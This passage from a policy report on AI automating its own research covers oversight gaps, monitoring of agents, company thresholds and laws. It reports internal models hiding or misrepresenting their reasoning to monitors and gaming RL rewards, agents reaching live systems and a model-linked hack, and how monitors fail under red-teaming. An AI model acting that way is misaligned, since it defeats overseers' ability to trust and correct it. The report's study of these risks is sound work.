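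*RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, which sells AI courses, collects similar suspicions. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The analyst Michael Spencer noted that the latest very large funding rounds for new companies had gone to those working on self-improvement. The article concludes that recursive self-improvement is distant and that talk of danger threatens useful innovation, though DeepLearning.AI has its own business reasons to prefer that conclusion.

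Google DeepMind competes for the same staff and customers as the other two companies, yet in October it reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. If claims of acceleration were mainly advertising, one would expect all three companies to make them in their official documents. However, companies also have reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report, so the same caution should apply to denials.

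The claim also has disadvantages for Anthropic. It gives governments a reason to regulate the company, and ABC News contrasted METR's finding of a doubled pace with Amodei's own calls to slow down.

People's forecasts also do not follow their financial interests very closely. Clune has a company that depends on self-improving AI, but he gives the technology only a 10% chance of arriving within two years. Kokotajlo and Christiano, who have no such company, expect dramatic change sooner. Erdil and his co-founder Matthew Barnett run Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate software engineering, but both are sceptical of a rapid takeoff. Barnett points to bottlenecks in compute and data, though Mechanize makes training data and would profit from a shortage of it.

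The commercial motive is a good reason to discount claims that only the company can check, such as OpenAI's announcement that it has an automated research intern. It is also a reason to treat March 2028 as a target that helps attract investors and staff rather than as a neutral estimate. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Kwa's model, because anyone can change the model's assumptions.

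## What risks arise before AI can build its successor alone?

AI that does only part of the work of building its successor may already be a risk, even if full automation is years away. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too advanced for an expert to understand. People might also miss flaws that one model passes on to the next. If progress speeds up, people have less time to adapt their defences, and if companies keep their best models to themselves, few outsiders can see what is coming. Some of these risks exist even if progress doesn't accelerate.

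### People may approve what they do not understand

Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Automating AI R&D can widen the gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who know the code well enough to check it. This risk would exist even if automation did not speed up AI progress.

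Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This slows the company down, but it keeps control as long as every change waits until someone has read it. The danger is that people will clear the queue by reading less carefully. If an engineer still has one hour a day for reviewing and eight times as much code arrives, they can spend only an eighth as much time on each line. An engineer who has stopped writing code may also be slower to spot mistakes in it.

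Bodkin and colleagues quote staff who think this is already happening. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier, but now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another copy has produced. These remarks by individuals don't show how common the practice is.

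Some broader evidence comes from outside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on the work of automated accounts, though the code may have needed fewer. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. The effect may be smaller for experts working on code they already know.

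The usual measures of success can't show whether engineers are missing AI errors. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude, or take over from it, less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Such a steep rise probably reflects mostly better work, but less attentive engineers would also push the figure up because they would miss more errors.

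AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But if there were eight times as much code, with the same number of bugs per line, people would still have more than five times as many bugs to find as before, even after a third were removed.

### One blocked action in 47,000

In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it oversees its agents. The snapshot covered about 30,000 agents, and the company's controls blocked roughly one action in 47,000.

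Such a low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the controls miss most of what they attempt. Suppose each agent takes 500 actions a day, for a total of 15 million. The controls would block about 320 a day. If they catch every harmful action, agents attempted at most 320. If they catch only a tenth, agents could have attempted about 3,200, of which nearly 2,900 went through.

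To find out which is closer to the truth, testers can have an agent attempt sabotage and measure how often the controls detect it. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming. METR ran a pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Anthropic's block rate would be much more informative alongside a result from a test like this.

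The number of agents is also hard to interpret without the number of people watching them. Wheatley points out that agents delegate dozens of tasks to further agents, so a single instruction can set off more work than the person who gave it could follow. Even perfect controls on agents' actions would not show that anyone understands the results. Controls can stop an agent from opening a system it has no permission to use, but not from writing training code that looks plausible and is subtly wrong, because the agent is allowed to write training code.

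### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Models now write training data for other models, score their answers and help to test them. Suppose a model has learned to claim success when its code only appears to work. If it helps to write the scoring rules for its successor, those rules may reward the same behaviour. If it also helps to test the successor, it may not flag that behaviour as a fault. Bodkin and colleagues warn that people may never detect such a flaw, and that fixing it would be expensive because the company would have to retrain the model.

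This risk also requires only AI R&D automation, and there is good evidence for parts of the causal chain. In the automated safety study described earlier, training data written by one Claude model changed the behaviour of a more capable one. The data was meant to remove faults, but the same method could introduce them. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that an Anthropic experiment showed one way flawed training incentives can lead to broader misbehaviour. There is no publicly known case of a frontier model passing an unwanted aim to its successor by working on the successor's training.

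Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent but less well understood. Whether it would compound depends largely on testing. Suppose each new model inherits every flaw left in the previous one and acquires ten more by accident, and testing then removes 80% of the total. The number of surviving flaws settles at 2.5. If testing removes only half, it settles at ten. At that rate of removal, flaws would keep multiplying only if each surviving flaw led to more than two in the next model before testing. That could happen if a flaw made a model worse at testing its successor, or if a model deliberately protected its own aims. Flaws could therefore compound even if gains in capability did not.

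Testing may be getting harder. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Mills's sources also said that as models become more capable, they get better at gaming the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens or under what conditions.

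In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity professionals on the company's report.

### Less time to build defences

If capability jumps come closer together, defenders have less time to respond to each one. This risk depends on acceleration, but it is the same whether AI or extra chips caused the acceleration.

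Suppose defenders need 90 days to repair the software weaknesses that a new model can exploit. If a much better model arrives every 120 days, they finish 30 days before the next one arrives. If one arrives every 60 days, they never catch up.

In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has since moved from finding such flaws to patching them. The discoveries help defenders, who can't patch flaws they haven't found, but also show that a single model can create a backlog of repairs that people can't quickly clear.

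The available time had already shrunk before AI did much of the research. Progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, so the same gain has since taken about half as long. It is less certain whether the time is now halving again. METR found a doubled pace, but the finding covers only Anthropic, and METR's researchers remain quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

Testing also takes time. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". According to the commentary on its risk report, it did so with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between strong models.

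Faster research would be less worrying if safety research sped up just as much. Chan and colleagues think it may not, because safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. They note that little data exists on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams.

About 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety in its September snapshot. That share is an imperfect measure of the company's effort on safety, because some safety research, such as the automated safety study, needs very little compute. A single snapshot also doesn't show a trend. If the company's R&D compute triples in a year and the share stays at 6%, safety compute triples too.

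The 6% also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition but accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly. They would count unclear cases as capabilities research. A company that counted them as safety research instead could report a higher safety share without changing what it does.

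METR could not confirm the figure, because Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that outside auditors should regularly verify such figures at every frontier company.

### Models that outsiders cannot examine

Any company can hold back a product, so a gap between internal and public models can exist even if none of the four claims is true. AI R&D automation makes the gap more important, because the company can use the model it holds back to develop the next one. Acceleration also widens the gap. At 17 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month delay before release creates a gap of 8.5 points, or 17 points if the pace doubles.

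CSET found in 2025 that companies often used new models for AI research before releasing them. By November 2026, Mills's sources described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. Mathematical results also support this part of their account. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

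More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. They said these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety.

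Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they don't show what most employees think, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

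Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is right, because an internal model may have access to the code and data used to build its successor. Withholding the model from release keeps it away from criminals, but does little to prevent its flaws from carrying over to the successor.

Secrecy may also lead outsiders to underestimate the danger. If they can test only public models, their knowledge of what AI can do is out of date by however long the company waits to release its models. CSET considers increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" because the research could speed up dramatically and produce dangerous systems before anyone outside was prepared.

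The people who control the internal models could also gain power. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. Employees are one such check because they can object, resign or talk to the press, as Mills's sources did. An AI agent doing the same job may do none of these things. So far, though, this is a prediction. In 2026 the companies were still hiring and selling access to strong models.

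### What has gone wrong so far

Unreleased models have already caused trouble outside the companies that built them. Mills attributes several of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to such models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. METR's president testified about the hack, which involved OpenAI, to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Anthropic's agents also gained access to live systems. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic has since reduced standing access to its models' weights and to customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and expanded monitoring. It also requires organisations that test certain unreleased models to keep them off the internet by default.

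These two incidents caused documented harm and show that a model can be dangerous before its release. They are weaker evidence about AI's role in building AI, because models that no one used for research could have caused the same harm during a safety test, and neither incident involved a successor with inherited flaws.

The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring are closer to a near miss, because testers found them by deliberately looking. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse. This shows how long a careful company can overlook a fault in its own safeguards, though it isn't evidence about AI-written code.

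The most serious outcomes have so far been inferred rather than observed. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to the use of AI in AI research, and there is no public evidence that unwanted aims compound from one model to the next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

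### Do the same tools make AI development safer?

AI could also narrow the oversight gap. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents around the clock, which employees would not accept. Agents may come to make fewer errors than people, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check what matters. Programmers already rely on machine code that few of them read, and their programs mostly do what they intended.

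The automated safety study showed that safety research benefits too. People at Anthropic still approve changes, even in the work that Claude leads. The company's employment study found no sign that agent-written code breaks more often.

This is a strong reply to the idea that automation must make AI development less safe, but it is less convincing as a claim that the risk is already under control. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve a result without understanding it, so they propose auditing what staff understand. The record without a catastrophe is also short, because Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development as recently as February 2026.

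Partial automation is already a risk, but the harm so far has been limited, and how much worse it could get depends on whether checking keeps pace with output. If people can't read everything, AI will have to do much of the checking, and that works well only if the model that checks makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten still gets through when they have the same blind spots. Companies could measure how much reviewers' mistakes overlap by planting known flaws in code and training data and comparing which ones each model and each human reviewer misses.

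## Do existing rules and company policies cover AI used to build AI?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have safety policies that cover AI used to build AI, but each company judges for itself when its policy calls for further measures. Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover this use less directly, and many of the duties they create begin only when a company releases a model.

The policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance and tests its models for it. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use biological weapons. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic filters requests and guards the model against theft. Much of the danger in this case comes from customers, so many of the protections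 can wait until release. A model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous earlier, because the company's own staff use it before release.

Thresholds once had firmer consequences at Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

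### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated R&D that the company can cross in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed. For the doubling to count, the new pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuing trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

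In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, researchers would need to get about 3.5 times as much done to reach that speed, so doubling their output would not be enough.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. From March 2025 it had two thresholds, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold for research, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier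 to measure.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI greatly speeds up research that would otherwise have slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This may be happening at Google. Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But staff at such a company would rely on AI as heavily, and have as much of its work to check, as staff at a company whose pace of progress had doubled.

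### Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing eight days later to say it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the amended filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

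Outsiders had already disagreed about how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by mid-July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. Cotra read METR's November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Using forecasts makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because test scores lag behind the research that produced them. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

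### What changes at the threshold

Anthropic plans ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and had already begun this work by April. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It intends to test Claude systematically for unwanted aims, and to try to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. It also plans to publish its findings and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them.

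None of this requires Anthropic to slow its research. Under the policy, it has to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor and lacks a strong argument that it can contain the risk of catastrophe, or if all competitors at this level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. OpenAI and Google are close behind, so Anthropic would find it hard to show a clear lead, and it would need a great deal of information about its rivals' safeguards to show that the second condition applies. The threshold therefore brings more monitoring and disclosure but probably no pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap in which Anthropic accepts that rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with rules on the pace of research.

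The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. They include protecting the numbers that make up a model with security at roughly the fourth of five levels devised by RAND, a research organisation. They also include controls that could stop a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic warns that at this stage AI systems might do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence.

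It is also unclear which models the new duties cover. The rules on delay, and a stricter rule on outside review, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. But a doubled pace describes a whole company's research, rather than a single model, and Anthropic believes its newest released model has not crossed the threshold. The company has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

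### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google divide the same territory differently. This table compares the thresholds in the three companies' policies.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Main consequence | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Stronger security, monitoring and outside review | Met, based on expected models (November 2026) |
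| Google, acceleration | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | RAND level 3 security and a safety case | No significant end-to-end acceleration (October 2026) |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | RAND level 4 security and a safety case | People remain involved (October 2026) |
| OpenAI, High | AI is worth a very good mid-career engineer to every researcher | Stronger security | GPT-5.3-Codex below it (February 2026) |
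| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | GPT-5.3-Codex below it (February 2026) |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) does not put a number on "substantially", so a speed-up of 1.5 times might cross Google's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google tests its models for early warning signs and may also use data on its own progress, since it doubts that anyone else will put significantly more effort into AI R&D than it does. Using progress data is sensible because AI can speed up a company's research without any single model doing well on a test of research ability.

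Once a model crosses either threshold, Google's governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release and before any high-risk internal use. Further development doesn't need this approval. Google also has a lower threshold for models that might be able to get around basic oversight, and its periodic risk assessments for such models must consider high-risk internal use. But the full assessment of whether a new model has crossed a threshold is due only before its first release outside the company. A model could therefore work on its successor for months before that assessment is due, although Google monitors models during development and might notice a crossing sooner.

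OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, distinguishes most sharply between release and development. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical threshold has the strongest consequence in the table but is far harder to reach than Anthropic's. Under Greenblatt's rule, making progress five times as fast would take an uplift of about 19.

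OpenAI's February finding is also too old to be good evidence of its current position, because its researchers now rely on agents far more. But the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is a much lower standard than a mid-career engineer. OpenAI has shown that it will act on uncertain evidence on cybersecurity, where it announced in 2026 that it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical.

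*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI certifies its own results. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside organisations tested the model for dangerous biological and cyber abilities and for deliberately underperforming on tests, but none tested it for self-improvement. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines what safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. That weakens the promise to halt, because OpenAI could later choose a standard it already meets.

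### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

A threshold set at full automation can miss most of the acceleration that comes before it. If AI instantly did 95% of a laboratory's research, the laboratory could work up to 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, but it would still need staff for the other 5%.

METR raised this problem in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

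METR's other main criticisms concerned a survey of how staff used the model. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report.

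Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review to cover the expected changes. Anthropic's August report used leading indicators, as METR had recommended, though METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. So outside review seems to have improved the evidence, but it came months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

Nobody has found a threshold that is both easy to check and closely tied to the danger. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A threshold based on whether AI can replace every researcher is fairly concrete, but the answer may come too late to act on. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is closer to what people worry about, but METR could not measure the pace precisely even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

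### Limits on what Claude does for others

A company can also restrict what its models do for customers. In June 2026 Anthropic limited Claude's help with frontier model development. Critics object that such limits protect an incumbent, since Anthropic's own staff build new models with Claude every day and a newcomer would get less help. The objection is strong if the limits apply only to outsiders. In that case they might slow the spread of AI-assisted AI research, but they would do nothing about the risks inside Anthropic, where Claude already takes part in most of this work. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. That wait does apply to its own staff, but it is short.

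### What the law requires for internal use

Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic disclosed this in a document for investors, which it filed because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The AI laws deal mainly with catastrophic harm rather than the speed of research.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and explicitly covers companies' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and explain how the company reviews its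 safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. These duties apply whether or not the company has released the model to the public.

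The rules still let each company choose its own thresholds and methods. The state doesn't publish the summaries. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so a company whose AI had doubled the pace of its research would not have to report the doubling in itself. A company must publish a report on a particular model, including a summary of its risk assessments, only when it releases that model.

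New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including on internal use, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four main risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As part of this, they have to consider a model's ability to automate AI research. They assess a model throughout its development and send the EU's AI Office a report on it by the time they put it on the European market.

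A model that never reaches that market may escape these duties. The preamble to the AI Act excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. One could argue that a model used to build the next commercial model is essential to a product. But the exclusion could still allow a company to keep its strongest system in-house, use it for research and sell only what that system produces.

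OpenAI's frameworks show how legal and voluntary rules differ. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with these laws, and its four risk categories match those in the European code. Self-improvement is a separate category in the voluntary Preparedness Framework but not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it may partly fall under loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

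GovAI points out that all three sets of rules build on company policies, which helps explain why the rules leave so much to the companies. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework that the company published under SB 53. But Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, so the state may not be able to enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

One of those promises goes further than the public reporting that California requires. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has to publish an analysis of those risks within 30 days. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before its release. If it had made such a determination on the first day, the analysis would have been due about 12 days before release. But the 30 days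 start only when the company makes the determination, so a slow internal assessment delays publication.

### Fourteen measures of automation

Regulators can't set sensible rules for automated research without knowing how much of it there is. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to help track it. Some measure what AI can do, such as trials that compare people with AI. Others measure how companies use it, such as how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes on capital, like computing equipment, rather than staff. A third group covers oversight, including what permissions AI systems have, how often they make high-stakes decisions and how often they try to subvert the research process.

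No single metric is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI makes more high-stakes decisions and its work also contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest that companies investigate serious defects to find out who or what reviewed the faulty work and how long the defect went unnoticed. A high rate of defects that passed human review would suggest that reviewers were no longer reading carefully.

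Companies have reasons to keep some of these figures secret, since how they divide computing power between projects can reveal their plans. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Governments could start with four metrics: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share of spending. Outsiders could meanwhile estimate headcount and computing power from public sources.

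Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures of this kind in September, but each chose its own measures, so the figures can't be compared. Mandatory reporting with common definitions would fix that, but a government still couldn't tell from the figures when to act. This is the main objection of Bodkin and colleagues, who ask what value of any such metric would indicate too much risk.

### Testing whether people understand the work

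Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, with a clear point at which work stops. Independent auditors inside a company would choose a finished piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers could not use AI during the meeting. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would answer for all of it, however much AI had done.

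The researchers would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they carried out the work, and to know the findings and analysis well. They would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. The team could divide this knowledge among its members, as long as someone understood each key aspect.

A team that failed would have to stop developing that piece of work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the team fixed the problem. After a pattern of failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal.

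Auditors could check only a sample, which would reveal widespread problems more reliably than isolated ones. Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 pieces of work and the auditors examine 20 at random. If staff don't understand 100 of the pieces, the auditors have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, but the chance falls to 18% if staff don't understand only 10. Bodkin and colleagues expect some benefit even for work that nobody audits, because experiments have shown that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable for the result.

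Some industries already test people as well as products. Nuclear operators, for example, must show that they understand the systems they run. But those systems rest on well-understood principles, whereas much about AI models remains unexplained even to their developers. People can also understand a piece of code thoroughly and still miss a subtle flaw, so the audits would not replace tests of the models or controls on what agents can do.

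The audits would also conflict with the way companies now work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was moving towards a stage where Claude starts most agents itself and people intervene only in exceptional cases. To pass an audit, staff would have to spend time studying work they could otherwise simply accept, losing some of the speed that automation provides. A company that did this alone could fall behind its rivals.

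## Should governments wait, prepare or slow development?

Governments have to choose a policy on automated AI research before anyone knows how much AI speeds up its own development. If AI is just a useful tool for engineers, a slowdown would delay its benefits without making anyone safer. If each generation of AI already speeds up the next enough to sustain the process, a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act. This table gives the downsides of each policy in three possible situations.

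| What is happening now | Wait | Prepare | Slow down now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a useful tool, and progress keeps its old pace | No cost | Some public money and officials' time | Benefits such as new medicines arrive later, with no gain in safety |
| AI has raised the pace, which then holds steady | Defences and oversight fall behind, but governments can still catch up | Some harm occurs before the plans take effect | Benefits arrive later, and cautious countries may lose ground |
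| Each round of improvement speeds up the next | Possibly irreversible harm, with only months to react | The plans may be too weak or come too late | If some developers don't slow down, the least careful take the lead |

The evidence from Anthropic fits the middle row best. METR found that the pace there had doubled, and rough estimates suggest that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Modest errors in those estimates would move Anthropic to the bottom row. Google's official figures still fit the top row.

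Preparing costs the least if it turns out to be the wrong policy. Amodei fears, among other things, that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the damage is $500 billion. A $1 billion programme that prevents 10% of such disasters is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A slowdown that prevents 50% of them but costs $100 billion in delayed benefits is worth it only if the chance is above 40%.

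These numbers are invented, and the second result depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. For someone who thinks a runaway loop could kill everyone, a slowdown is justified even if the chance is far below 1%. Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence about the pace of AI research and still disagree about whether to slow it.

### Why lead time matters

The case for waiting is that the evidence is improving quickly. A rule written in 2025 would have used thresholds that even Anthropic has since abandoned. But waiting works only if a government can act soon after the evidence arrives. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, a slow-moving character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

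International limits on AI research would be particularly slow to set up, because each country would want to check that the others were complying. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for such checks, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Most of the promising methods have no working prototype.

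Suppose the technology takes three years to build. If Kwa's model is right and AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032, governments could start as late as 2029. If Clark is right that AI could probably build its own successor by the end of 2028, they should have started in 2025. Preparing early is cheap, so it makes sense to plan for the earlier date even if the later one seems more likely.

Governments could also have little warning. In the worst case that Fist and colleagues consider, jumps in ability as large as the one from Claude Mythos would come every week or even every day. Time is short even without recursive self-improvement. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences.

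A government that waits may also end up with worse policies. Fist and colleagues expect that if something goes badly wrong, the public will demand action and politicians will adopt whatever policies are already available. One example is a proposed national ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also hold back every other use of AI. New York has already paused permits for the largest data centres.

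### Preparing without slowing down

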